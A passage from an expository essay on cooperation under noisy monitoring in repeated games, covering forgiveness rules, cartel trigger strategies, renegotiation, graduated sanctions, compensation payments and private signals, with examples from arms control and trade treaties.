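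Tit-for-two-tats came 30th. At this error rate, there is an 84% chance that noise will cause two errors in a row during a 200-round match, so even two honest players will sometimes set off retaliation. The rule also protects poorly against exploitation. Against programs outside the collusive teams, it reached mutual cooperation in 55% of rounds and cooperated with a defecting opponent in 20%. The Derived Belief Strategy, which judges each defection against the opponent's record, reached mutual cooperation about as often (54%) but cooperated with a defecting opponent in only 15% of rounds. Its method works best with opponents who behave consistently, and its lead over tit-for-tat was only about 5%, in a field that included 60 colluding programs.

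### Cheating within the margin of error

The standard objection to leniency is that a rival will learn its limits and cheat up to them. Tit-for-two-tats is the clearest example. A rival that alternates between defecting and cooperating never defects twice in a row, so it averages 4 points a round while its victim averages 1.5. Timmermans identifies this as the best way to exploit the rule.

A subtler rival hides its cheating among the expected errors. The monitoring described earlier raises an alarm after 10% of honest rounds and 80% of violations, so an honest rival will set off about 10 alarms in 100 rounds, with a standard deviation of 3. If A allows for bad luck by acting only on more than 16 alarms, an honest rival has about a 2% chance of exceeding that threshold. A rival that cheats in five of the 100 rounds can expect 13.5 alarms and has about a 16% chance of exceeding it. The rival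 gains 10 extra points from those five violations, and A loses 15. A also cannot prove that any particular alarm came from a real violation.

Poor monitoring also lowers the safe limit on generosity. The limit of 1/3 applies when A sees every violation and its rival cares about the next round as much as this one. With δ at 0.9, the limit drops to 0.26. With the monitoring above, a violation raises the chance of an alarm by only 70 percentage points, so even if A retaliates for every alarm, the violator loses an average of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points, barely more than the 2 it gained. Even a perfectly patient rival would be deterred only if A let no more than about one alarm in 20 pass. Leniency is therefore riskiest where false alarms make it most useful. *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* describes this trade-off in general terms.

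Defenders of leniency reply that generous tit-for-tat forgives at random, so a rival cannot know which violation will go unpunished. Timmermans compared it with rules that lie between tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats, and found that for each of them some version of generous tit-for-tat both scored better and was harder to exploit. When Knight and colleagues added strategies from a later tournament to Axelrod's field, without noise, generous tit-for-tat with g at about 1/3 came third, one place above tit-for-tat, so its generosity did little harm even when there were no errors to correct. Still, generous tit-for-tat is safe only in a limited sense. At g = 1/3 an unconditional defector earns 2.33, less than it would from cooperating, but the generous player earns only 0.67. A rival who cares more about getting ahead than about its own total might therefore choose to defect.

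Leniency can also depend on the opponent's record. One program from 1980, by Otto Borufsen, mostly plays tit-for-tat but can break out of alternating and mutual defection. Every 25 rounds it reviews the opponent's conduct and switches to defection if the opponent looks random or hostile. It stayed in the top ten in the 2025 rerun with noise. Such reviews punish persistent cheating but leave room for some cheating below the threshold. A rival who knew how the Derived Belief Strategy counts violations could cheat a few times, behave well until the count returned to zero, and begin again. Au and Nau suggest that a formal statistical test would be better than their counter.

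Finally, some exploitation may be worth tolerating. In the example above, A earns 285 points over 100 rounds despite the five violations, provided that the alarms stay below its threshold. Two honest tit-for-tat players with the same monitoring would each average 256 points per 100 rounds in the long run, so A loses less to the hidden cheat than it would to its own false alarms. This depends on each violation being small. If one undetected violation took 100 points from A instead of 3, it would wipe out everything that leniency had saved.

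## Trigger strategies and the price of false alarms

The rules so far try to keep an error from causing much retaliation. Players who use a trigger strategy instead accept that false alarms will sometimes bring punishment. They cooperate until a signal crosses a set threshold, then punish for a period fixed beforehand or, in the extreme case called grim trigger, for ever. Economists developed milder versions to explain cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high.

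### A cartel that sees only the price

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled firms that sell an identical product and choose only how much to produce. The firms earn the most together by holding output down, as a monopolist would. But each firm could earn more by producing more than its share while the others hold back.

No firm sees what the others produce. All of them see the market price, which depends on total output and on random changes in demand that nobody observes. A low price may therefore mean that demand was weak or that somebody secretly overproduced. To deter overproduction, the firms agree on a trigger price and proceed as follows:

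1. Each firm produces its restricted share as long as the price stays at or above the trigger.
2. If the price falls below the trigger, every firm switches to its Cournot output, the larger amount it would produce without a cartel. At that level, no firm gains by changing its own output alone.
3. This price war lasts a fixed number of periods, whatever the price does in the meantime. All the firms then return to their restricted shares.

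A firm that overproduces earns more today, but it pushes the price down, which makes a price war more likely. The agreement holds if the profit from a little extra output is no larger than the added risk of a price war multiplied by what the war would cost the firm.

Let M be a firm's expected profit per period while the cartel is working, C its profit during a price war, F the chance that the price falls below the trigger in a normal period, and N the length of the war. Membership in the cartel is then worth

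C / (1 − δ) + (M − C) / (1 − δ + (δ − δᴺ⁺¹)F).

The first term is what the firm would earn without a cartel. The second is its gain from collusion, which shrinks as price wars become longer or more frequent. Very patient firms keep about 1/(1 + NF) of that gain. Green and Porter give an example with weekly prices, a 2.5% chance of a trigger each week and price wars of ten weeks, roughly what Porter had estimated for American rail freight in the 1880s. A price war then breaks out about once a year, and the firms keep 80% of the gain from collusion.

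### Punishment when everybody has complied

If the firms have chosen the trigger price and the length of the price war well, none of them ever overproduces. Each firm knows this because it understands the others' costs well enough to work out that complying is their most profitable choice. When the price falls below the trigger, the firms conclude that demand was weak, but they start the price war anyway.

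The earlier odds calculation gives the same answer, because the odds of cheating before the alarm are zero here, and zero times any likelihood ratio is zero.

Punishing low prices serves a purpose even when the firms are certain that their rivals are innocent, because that certainty depends on the punishment. If they expected to ignore low prices, each would overproduce, since doing so would carry no risk, and a low price would no longer prove that demand was weak. Once a price war has begun, no firm gains by holding its output down, since the others are already producing at the Cournot level.

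Green and Porter used this result to challenge the usual reading of price wars. In their model, a sudden fall in prices followed by a recovery comes from a cartel that is working as its members intended. Economists had taken this pattern as a sign that a cartel had broken down and re-formed, or that established firms were driving off a newcomer. Some argued that regulators could leave such markets alone because collusion kept failing there on its own. By the same logic, two states could suspend a treaty after an ambiguous signal even though neither had cheated or misjudged the evidence. The prospect of such suspensions would make compliance worthwhile the rest of the time.

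The model's assumptions are demanding. The industry must be stable, and the firms must know each other's costs, watch the same price, and have no way to punish one member separately. Governments seldom know a rival's incentives that well. If A thinks there is even a small chance that B would cheat whatever the consequences, an alarm is again evidence against B. The model also does not account for deliberate cheating, which happens in real cartels.

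### The cost in a game with two signals

The loss is easier to calculate in a simpler game, a version of the repeated partnership that *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) studied. Each side gets 1 a round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and a player who cheats a cooperating partner gets 1 + g. After every round, both sides see the same signal, either good or bad. A bad signal has probability p if both cooperated and q if one of them cheated, so the likelihood ratio is L = q/p. Here g = 0.5, so cheating is less tempting than in earlier sections, where the payoffs correspond to g = 1 on this scale.

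If the false-alarm rate is 20% and the detection rate is 50%, cheating raises the chance of punishment by 30 percentage points. Cheating also gains a player 0.5 points, so the punishment must take away 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67 points, to cancel that gain. Players who never cheat are still punished after 20% of rounds. They lose an average of 0.33 points a round this way and keep 0.67 of the 1 point they earn by cooperating.

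The general result takes three lines of algebra. Let v be the average value of the agreement, scaled so that receiving 1 in every round is worth 1, and let d be the drop in that value when a punishment begins. The value equation is

v = (1 − δ) + δ(v − pd).

This round's payoff of 1 has a weight of 1 − δ. The future has a weight of δ and is worth v, less the chance of a false alarm times the drop. Compliance is the better choice if the expected loss from cheating is at least as large as the gain:

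δ(q − p)d ≥ (1 − δ)g.

A larger drop than necessary only hurts the players after false alarms, so the best agreement satisfies this condition exactly. Substituting the resulting δd into the value equation gives

**v = 1 − pg/(q − p) = 1 − g/(L − 1).**

If a punishment consists of T rounds of mutual defection followed by a return to cooperation, then d = v(1 − δᵀ), which determines T. The table uses g = 0.5 and q = 0.5, with δ = 0.95 to calculate T.

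| False-alarm rate (p) | Likelihood ratio (L) | Best average value | Rounds of punishment | Lowest δ that can sustain cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.67 | 3 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 1.67 | 0.25 | 15 | 0.91 |
| 1/3 or more | 1.5 or less | 0 | no length is enough | none |

The exact lengths are 1.25, 2.75 and 14.6 rounds. Rounding them up to whole rounds lowers the values slightly, to 0.92, 0.65 and 0.25. Players could get the full 0.94 by punishing for one round and then holding a public lottery with a 25% chance of a second round.

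As false alarms become more common, they do more damage because they start punishments more often and require each one to be longer. Cheating raises the chance of a bad signal by 45 percentage points when p is 0.05, but by only 20 when p is 0.3, so the threat must be more severe to have the same effect. With 15-round punishments and a false alarm after every three or four rounds of cooperation, two honest states would spend more than four-fifths of their time punishing each other. Once p reaches 1/3, even permanent punishment cannot deter cheating, because false alarms have eliminated the agreement's value. In general, L must be greater than 1 + g.

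### Patience, evidence and looser limits

The discount factor does not appear in the formula for v, so once players are patient enough to reach the threshold in the table's last column, more patience gains them nothing. With p at 0.2, they get at most 0.67 a round whether δ is 0.75 or 0.99. A smaller proportional drop deters more patient players because they fear punishment more, but the punishment must still take 1.67 points from a player to offset the gain from cheating, and false alarms trigger it just as often.

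This is consistent with the folk theorem, under which sufficiently patient players can get close to full cooperation if public signals help to show who cheated. Two signals are too few for that, as Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, so players have to respond to evidence of cheating by destroying some of the gains from cooperation instead of moving them from the suspect to the victim. Patience helps more when the evidence points to a culprit, which is one reason to target a response. In *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) establish a more general limit on the strength of players' incentives. The limit depends on the players' patience, the precision of the monitoring and how much payoffs vary while everyone complies.

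Better evidence reduces the loss. Starting from a false alarm rate of p = 0.2 and a detection rate of q = 0.5, the players can double the likelihood ratio by halving false alarms or by detecting every violation. Either change raises the value from 0.67 to 0.875. Reducing false alarms further can raise the value to 0.99, at p = 0.01, but detection cannot rise above 100%. Under a trigger strategy, better detection helps honest players by letting them shorten the punishment, from three rounds to one if every violation is detected. It hurt two honest players using tit-for-tat.

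Less ambitious limits can also help. In *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, Porter (1981) found that a cartel generally does best by producing more than a monopolist would, and that greater uncertainty about demand never makes it optimal to produce less. Its members give up some profit in normal times so that price wars can be rarer and shorter. Suppose a looser missile limit in an arms agreement reduces the value of mutual compliance from 1 to 0.9 and the gain from cheating from 0.5 to 0.3, while the accuracy of monitoring does not change. The best average value is then 0.9 − 0.3/(L − 1).

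| False-alarm rate | Tight limit | Loose limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.35 | cannot hold | 0.20 |

The states gain more from the tight limit when monitoring is good and from the loose limit when it is poor. At a false-alarm rate of 0.35, they could keep only the loose limit. This comparison assumes that violations of the two limits are equally easy to detect, and whether that is true depends on the weapon.

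The formula gives the best result for players who always cooperate until a bad signal appears and who then suffer equally. Cavounidis and colleagues describe a way to do slightly better. In their example, a bad signal has a 10% chance if both players cooperate, 20% if one defects and 90% if both do. A player who occasionally defects on purpose therefore makes a partner's cheating much easier to detect. But players will randomise only if they are exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting, which requires rewards tuned to the precise discount factor. Cavounidis and colleagues prove that such schemes fail if the players know only that everyone is patient. A trigger strategy depends less on the exact discount factor. At a false-alarm rate of 0.2, the three-round punishment deters any rival whose δ is above about 0.91.

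### Planned punishment and retaliation spirals

To an outsider, a planned punishment can look like a retaliation spiral, since in both cases a false alarm leads two compliant states to stop cooperating. In a spiral, each side keeps punishing in response to the other's last punishment. Under a trigger strategy, both sides start punishing in the same round, in response to the same signal, and neither reacts to what the other does during the punishment. They return to cooperation on a date they could have worked out when the punishment began.

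The planned version usually loses far fewer points. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a public alarm with 1% false alarms and 99% detection, and δ at 0.95, two rounds of punishment are enough to deter cheating, so the two players lose 8 points in total to a false alarm. If they play tit-for-tat instead, and each move has a 1% chance of reversal, then after one error they lose 1 point a round between them until another error interrupts them, which takes about 50 rounds on average.

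In the historical record, a breakdown in cooperation with a fixed length, a simultaneous start and an end without concessions would suggest a planned punishment. Alternating or growing reprisals, or a series of complaints about the other side's latest response, would suggest a spiral.

A planned punishment can turn into a spiral of retaliation if the plan is unclear. Suppose A thinks a suspension lasts three rounds and B thinks it lasts five. When A returns to cooperation in the fourth round, B is still defecting, and A mistakes this for a new violation. Green and Porter note that firms could in principle arrive at a trigger strategy without discussing it, but consider an explicit agreement more natural because the firms have to coordinate so closely. The plan also works only with a public signal.

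### The temptation to call off the punishment

The parties have a reason not to carry out a planned punishment. In the example with 20% false alarms, each side can expect an average of 0.58 a round if they go through with the suspension and 0.67 if they resume cooperation at once. Both know that nobody cheated. If their diplomats can meet, one will surely propose dropping the matter, and the other has good reason to accept. But if both sides expect this every time, cheating brings 0.5 and goes unpunished, so the agreement collapses.

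Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, made this objection to threats that hurt the innocent as well as the guilty. They asked which agreements would survive if the players could renegotiate after every round. At a minimum, an agreement must never lead to a situation that is worse for both players than another situation the same agreement provides for. They called such an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof. The trigger strategy in the two-signal game fails this test because both players prefer the cooperative phase to the punishment phase.

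Punishing only the cheat avoids the problem. With the earlier payoffs, suppose that A cheats and must then cooperate for a round while B defects. A gets 0 and B gets 5. B would lose by waiving the punishment, so there is nothing to renegotiate, and A accepts it to return to cooperation. Contrite tit-for-tat recovers from an implementation error in much the same way. Farrell and Maskin point out in a shorter note that, in the prisoner's dilemma, such punishments can sustain mutual cooperation at the same discount factors as before. But the players have to know who cheated, which they don't in the two-signal game. Renegotiation also restricts collusion in most other games, including a two-firm version of Green and Porter's output game, even when the firms see each other's output perfectly.

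Cartels have used payments between members as a practical substitute. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011) describe cartels that compared each member's reported sales with its quota and partly enforced the quotas through payments based on how far sales exceeded them. A payment transfers profit from one member to another instead of destroying it, so the recipient has no reason to waive it. Such payments also require separate information about each member, even if that information is unreliable. Some agreements can survive renegotiation despite noise, and Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) construct examples for repeated games with imperfect public signals.

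Farrell and Maskin's test may also be too strict, because it assumes that players trust a fresh promise of cooperation as much as the original one. Pearce argues in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria* that the history of a game must affect what the players expect and which statements they find credible. If two governments abandoned an agreed penalty, they might reasonably doubt that they would enforce the next one, and that prospect could lead them to go through with the suspension.

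Waiving suspensions occasionally does less harm than always waiving them. Suppose that talks cancel half of all suspensions, at random, and that everyone anticipates this. With 20% false alarms, the states can compensate by lengthening each suspension from three rounds to six, and the average value of the agreement stays about the same. With 30% false alarms they can't, because at a discount factor of 0.95 even permanent punishment would no longer deter cheating. States with poor monitoring therefore have little room for diplomacy after an alarm.

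An experiment gives some reason to doubt that renegotiation is as damaging as the theory predicts. In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) had pairs of subjects set prices in a two-period game. If both chose the high price in the first period, each earned 60, but one could earn 114 by undercutting the other. In the second period, each earned 120 if both chose the high price, 90 if both chose the medium price and 30 if both chose the low price. A player who undercut gained 54 in the first period, and would lose only 30 in the second if the pair dropped to the medium price but 90 if they dropped to the low price, so only the threat of the low price could deter undercutting. Theory predicted that if the players could talk between the periods, they would always agree on the high price for the second. The threat would then disappear, and so would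 all collusion in the first period.

Subjects colluded most when they could talk between periods, even though they sometimes talked their way out of punishment and the financial penalties for cheating were the weakest of any version of the experiment that allowed communication. Subjects who had been cheated also used the chat to reproach their partners, often and "with great enthusiasm", and Cooper and Kühn think these reproaches replaced part of the penalties' deterrent effect. Every subject saw exactly what the other had done, so the reproaches went to people who had actually cheated. After a false alarm no one has done anything to be ashamed of, so reproaches would probably work less well as a substitute for punishment in the cases that Green and Porter describe.

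## How severe, how targeted and how fast a response should be

Under the trigger strategies above, every alarm leads to the same suspension, which hurts both sides equally. Actual evidence ranges from faint suspicion to near proof. Besides suspending an agreement or ignoring an alarm, governments can vary the size of a penalty, make one side bear it, or wait for more evidence.

### Harsh penalties for strong evidence

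Suppose that monitoring can produce either a weak alarm or a strong one. When both sides comply, the chance of a weak alarm is 18% and the chance of a strong one is 2%. If one side cheats, these rise to 30% and 20%. The combined chances match the 20% false-alarm rate and 50% detection rate of the earlier example. Each side again earns 1 point a round from cooperation and could gain 0.5 by cheating. Under every rule in the table, the response takes an average of 0.5 points more from a side that cheats than from one that complies, which is just enough to deter cheating.

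| Rule | Penalty after a weak alarm | Penalty after a strong alarm | Honest player's average loss per round | Value of the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same penalty for both | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Half penalty for weak alarms | 1.04 | 2.08 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Strong alarms only | 0 | 2.78 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The last rule has the largest penalty and does honest players the least harm. Each point of penalty for a strong alarm lowers an honest player's payoff by 0.02 points a round and a cheat's by 0.20, a difference of 0.18. Each point for a weak alarm lowers their payoffs by 0.18 and 0.30, a difference of 0.12. For the same deterrence, punishing weak alarms therefore harms honest players more than 13 times as much. It is better to shift the penalty from weak alarms to strong ones as long as the penalty for strong ones can still grow.

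Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, found this all-or-nothing pattern in Green and Porter's cartel model. Among agreements that treat all firms alike, one of the best uses only two levels of output and two sets of prices that trigger a switch between them. As Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, once a low price has set off a price war, the firms produce far more than they would without a cartel, and the lower they drive the price, the more likely they are to return to collusion. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, extended the result to a wider class of games and called it the "bang-bang" property, after the engineering term for controls that are either fully on or fully off,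 such as a simple thermostat.

Patience limits how selectively players can punish, because no punishment can take away more than the agreement is worth. In the example, punishing only strong alarms requires a discount factor of at least about 0.75, even if the punishment lasts forever. Players with a discount factor between 0.71 and 0.75 have to punish some weak alarms too.

A sharp cutoff also commits a government to act on evidence it would rather ignore. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) models a dispute in which one side takes territory or other resources and the other gets only a noisy signal of how much. For example, the responder may not know whether a new installation on a disputed island is civilian or military. If both sides see the signal and it is informative enough, the responder can deter large claims by accepting when the signal is below a fixed line and fighting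 when it is above. It must fight even though accepting would leave it better off at that moment, or both sides will conclude that deterrence has failed. Noisier monitoring makes conflict more likely. In a version of the model where fighting is irreversible, the probability that the two sides are in conflict approaches one over time.

### The case for graduated penalties

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water. Where their sharing arrangements had lasted, a first offence usually brought only a small penalty, and penalties rose with the seriousness of the offence and the offender's record. Ostrom called these graduated sanctions. A farmer who takes water out of turn in a drought may be desperate rather than dishonest. A small fine reminds the farmer that the neighbours are watching,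 without the lasting resentment that a heavy fine could cause.

Graduated sanctions conflict with the bang-bang result less than they seem to. Repeated alarms are stronger evidence than a single one, so a heavy penalty for repeat offenders, like the bang-bang rule, concentrates punishment where the evidence is strongest. The two differ on the first, small penalty, which would be zero under the bang-bang rule. Escobar and Llanes (2015), in *Cooperation Dynamics in Repeated Games of Adverse Selection*, find a pattern close to Ostrom's in a model of very patient players whose private circumstances change. The players forgive individual aggressive acts, which may only reflect such a change, but they count them and start punishing when the number looks suspicious.

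Trade agreements face a similar problem, because a government that means to comply may come under irresistible pressure to protect an industry. Rosendorff and Milner (2001) describe two solutions in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*. One comes from George Downs and David Rocke, who argue in *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995) that uncertainty about domestic politics leads governments to choose shorter punishments. The agreement then survives occasional lapses, but it must require less of governments because short punishments deter less. It falls short of the most cooperative treaty imaginable, but may be the best one available.

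The other solution is an escape clause, which lets a government suspend an obligation for a time if it accepts a penalty. The penalty must be neither too small nor too large. Suppose a government gains 2 points from protecting an industry in a normal year and 10 in a crisis, and would lose 8 if the whole agreement collapsed. If the penalty for using the clause is 1 point, the government will use it every year. If the penalty is 9, the government will do better in a crisis by breaking the agreement outright. If the penalty is between 2 and 8, the government will use the clause only in a crisis and then return to compliance.

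Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the postwar treaty that governed most world trade, a government using the escape clause had to negotiate compensation with the exporters it harmed or accept equivalent retaliation. This requirement discourages governments from exaggerating their difficulties, which matters when only they know how much political pressure they are under. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) analyses that case. Rosendorff and Milner note that the SALT agreements on Soviet and American nuclear arms had no escape clause. One likely reason is that a temporary tariff is easier to remove than extra missiles, which a government might not trust its rival to dismantle.

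Three assumptions largely decide whether harsh or graduated penalties work better:

- **Motives.** In the bang-bang models, everyone knows what the others want. If A doesn't know whether B is hostile or merely careless, a mild first response lets A see whether B changes its conduct, at little risk to the relationship if B is well-meaning.
- **Investigation.** The models offer no way to find out more after an alarm. Suppose instead that a weak alarm leads to an inspection that costs each side 0.1 points, confirms 90% of real violations and wrongly accuses 1% of innocent states. If the players punish strong alarms and confirmed weak ones, the necessary penalty falls from 2.78 points to 1.12. The value of the agreement rises slightly, from 0.94 to 0.96.
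- **Mistakes in judging evidence.** If analysts wrongly label a quarter of weak alarms as strong, the strong-alarms-only rule drops in value from 0.94 to 0.85. It still beats the half-penalty rule, which drops to 0.74. Mistakes favour milder penalties only if the harm grows faster than the penalty, for instance because an innocent state would tolerate several small penalties but would leave the agreement after one large one.

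### Compensation instead of joint punishment

With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a joint suspension takes 3 points from A only after a round and a half of mutual defection, and B loses 3 points as well. In the one-sided punishment described earlier, A keeps to the limit for a round while B exceeds it. A again loses 3 points, but B gains 2, so the combined loss is 1 point instead of 6.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, used such transfers to show that very patient players can come close to full cooperation despite noise. In the earlier game, where cooperation is worth 1 point a round and cheating gains 0.5, each side could have its own public alarm, with a 20% chance of sounding if that side is honest and a 50% chance if it cheats. Whenever an alarm sounds, the suspect transfers 1.67 points to the other side, the same penalty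 that was enough to deter cheating before. When both sides are honest, each loses 0.33 points a round on average to false alarms but receives the same amount from false alarms against the other, so the agreement is still worth the full 1 point a round. Joint punishment based on the same two alarms could preserve at most 0.67.

If the players cannot pay each other, they have to make these transfers through their future conduct, as when A keeps to the limit while B exceeds it. Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, explains why they usually cannot reach full efficiency this way. Full efficiency would require them to cooperate fully after every possible signal, but then an alarm would have no consequences and a player would gain by cheating.

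Transfers work only if the evidence helps to identify the culprit. Levin's two conditions are that each player's different actions produce different patterns of signals, and that the signals distinguish one player's cheating from another's. The blog post *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)* (2010) gives the rule of thumb that, for almost any set of probabilities, transfers can support cooperation if there are at least as many possible signals as the two players have actions between them. In the prisoner's dilemma each player has two actions, so four signals are enough. Two separate alarms provide four, since either, both or neither may sound, whereas a single alarm provides only two.

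Transfers are more expensive when monitoring only partly identifies who cheated. Suppose that B's cheating can also set off the alarm against A, and vice versa, and that a fifth of every payment is lost in transit.

| Chance that a player's cheating sets off the alarm against the other | Payment needed | Value of the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no more than usual) | 1.67 | 0.93 |
| 40% | 3.57 | 0.86 |
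| 45% | 5.00 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 8.33 | 0.67 |

In the last row, cheating is as likely to implicate the victim as the cheat. A player who cheats can expect to receive as many extra payments as it makes, so the only deterrent is the fifth of each payment that is lost. The agreement is then worth no more than it would be with joint punishment.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz describe a cartel in lysine, an amino acid, whose members first monitored each other by watching the market price. When it fell, the European firms blamed the American producer ADM, whose representative replied that "one can point a lot of fingers". ADM was overproducing, but the price alone could not prove it. The members then had their trade association collect each firm's sales every month, and firms that had sold more than their quota had to buy lysine from those that had sold less.

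Compensation, unlike joint punishment, lets the accuser profit from an alarm. If B can influence the monitoring or the verdict, it has a reason to make A's honest conduct look suspicious. Sending the payment to a third party removes that incentive, but the money is then lost to both players, as in a joint punishment.

### Why reacting too fast can destroy cooperation

Faster responses always help when players see every move perfectly, because a cheat has less time to profit, but they don't always help when monitoring is noisy. Pearce and colleagues separated three changes that have the same effect under perfect monitoring: a lower interest rate, more frequent decisions and faster reporting of evidence. Under imperfect monitoring their effects differ, and more frequent decisions or faster reporting can make cooperation harder.

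A single reading contains little information. If two firms sharing a market reconsider their output four times as often, the gain from cheating for one period falls to a quarter, but so does the evidence collected in that period. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that, for very short periods, the false-alarm rate needed to deter cheating in each period falls only to about half. With four times as many periods, the firms therefore face at least roughly twice as many false alarms a year. As the periods shorten further, price wars eventually wipe out everything the firms gain from colluding.

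In one numerical example, a perfect cartel would earn each firm 12.5% more than ordinary competition, but firms that adjust output 100 times a year can earn at most 1.5% more. A graph of prices over a longer period would make it obvious whether the firms were colluding, yet they cannot sustain collusion because random price movements hide a brief increase in one firm's output. Payments between the firms don't help either, since the price depends only on total output and so cannot show which firm overproduced.

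The result applies to information that accumulates gradually, such as a fluctuating price. If cheating instead produces occasional sudden events, such as an explosion at a secret test site, players can react quickly to each one and still sustain some cooperation. But if the sudden events are signs of compliance, players have to punish their absence. Over a short period even honest players will usually produce no such sign, so cooperation becomes impossible in the model of Pearce and colleagues.

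Pooling evidence over several rounds is the usual remedy for gradual noise. Take one alarm with a 20% false-alarm rate and a 50% detection rate, and suppose that the players act only if it sounds in at least three of five rounds. Two honest players reach that threshold with probability

10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.058.

If one side cheats in all five rounds, the probability is exactly 0.5. The likelihood ratio rises from 2.5 to about 8.6.

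| | Act on each alarm | Act on three alarms in five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of punishing honest players | 20% a round | 5.8% every five rounds |
| Chance of punishing constant cheating | 50% a round | 50% every five rounds |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.5 | 8.6 |
| Penalty needed | 1.67 | 10.9 |
| Value of the agreement | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Lowest δ that can sustain cooperation | 0.71 | 0.94 |

The penalty has to be so large to deter rivals who cheat only occasionally. Cheating in just one of the five rounds raises the chance of punishment from 5.8% to 10.4%, so only a severe penalty makes it unprofitable. Players also need more patience, both to make the larger penalty possible and because the penalty comes later. A rival can cheat for up to five rounds before anyone responds.

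Pooling also causes a problem if the players see the alarms as they happen. Two honest players have a 51% chance of hearing no alarms in the first three rounds. The total can then no longer reach three, so either side can cheat in the last two rounds without risking punishment. Cheating also adds no risk once three alarms have sounded, because punishment is already certain. The players can avoid this by having a third party withhold the results until the end of each five-round period, much as the lysine cartel relied on monthly figures. This helps only if neither side can see the results early. Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out that firms would openly agree to moderately slow decisions, but each would secretly want to react as often as possible, and the cartel would then fail.

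### Managing or enforcing compliance

These choices also divide scholars of international treaties. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argue for managing non-compliance instead of punishing it. According to *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), they believe states generally keep their agreements even though enforcement plays little part. In their view, violations usually result from ambiguous treaty language, insufficient administrative capacity, or social and economic changes beyond a state's control. They recommend consultation, better dispute settlement procedures, technical and financial help, and greater transparency. They also cite Axelrod's warning about long echoes of retaliation, which they think can do far more damage than overlooking a minor violation.

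Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but dispute the explanation. They compare treaties to school orchestras. An orchestra that rehearses less may make no more mistakes, but only because it has chosen easier music. Governments likewise tend to sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, so they would gain little by cheating, and the treaties need little enforcement.

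In a model of tariffs, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty, and both have a discount factor of 0.95. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a threat of only two periods of punishment. Deeper cuts need longer punishments because they increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefits of the treaty. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

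This is a strong objection to inferring from high compliance that enforcement is unnecessary, but it doesn't show that harsher enforcement would make ambitious treaties work, especially under noise. In the two-signal game, the best value was 1 − g/(L − 1), where g is the gain from cheating and L the likelihood ratio. With L at 2.5, doubling g from 0.5 to 1 halves the value from 0.67 to 0.33, and when g reaches 1.5 no punishment can sustain the agreement. With g at 1, raising L to 5 would increase the value to 0.75. Better evidence can therefore support cooperation when harsher punishment can't, and Chayes and Chayes recommend transparency as one remedy.

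The two sides disagree most about why states break agreements. If most violations come from confusion or incapacity, punishing them does the same harm as punishing false alarms. If many are deliberate, a policy of consultation lets cheats claim incapacity and keep cheating. A government's response to an offer of help can give some evidence of whether its violation is deliberate. A government that lacks the means to comply has good reason to accept technical assistance, even if foreign experts come with it, whereas one that is hiding a violation has reason to keep them out.

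## When neither side knows what the other saw

Joint suspensions and compensation payments work only if both sides know about the alarm that triggers them, but much of what states learn about each other is private. Suppose A's secret satellite wrongly shows B building a banned missile site, and A responds by resuming its own missile tests. B, which has built nothing, cannot tell whether A is reacting to a false alarm or breaking the agreement. If B retaliates, A will believe that B cheated first and then retaliated when caught.

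Private signals also weaken the threat behind a trigger strategy. Suppose A and B play the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, using grim trigger, with a discount factor of 0.9 and almost perfect private monitoring. A gets an alarm in the first round. The agreed strategy starts with cooperation, so if A believes B is following it, A concludes that the alarm is false. If the alarm were public, B would now start defecting and A would have to do the same. But B has probably seen nothing and will probably cooperate again. A can expect almost 30 points from ignoring the alarm and only about 14 from punishing B, so it ignores the alarm. B can foresee this, so the threat no longer deters B from defecting.

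Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe the same problem in the bargaining model where a responder deters large claims by fighting whenever the signal crosses a fixed threshold. If only the responder sees the signal, it is tempted to blame a bad reading on chance and accept the claim. In a large class of strategies, the responder then gains nothing in any equilibrium.

### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

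Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish misunderstanding from mistrust and misperception. Misunderstanding here means that B doesn't know what the satellite showed. Mistrust is uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities, such as A's doubt about whether B wants the missiles. Misperception is imperfect observation of a rival's actions, as when the satellite shows a site that doesn't exist.

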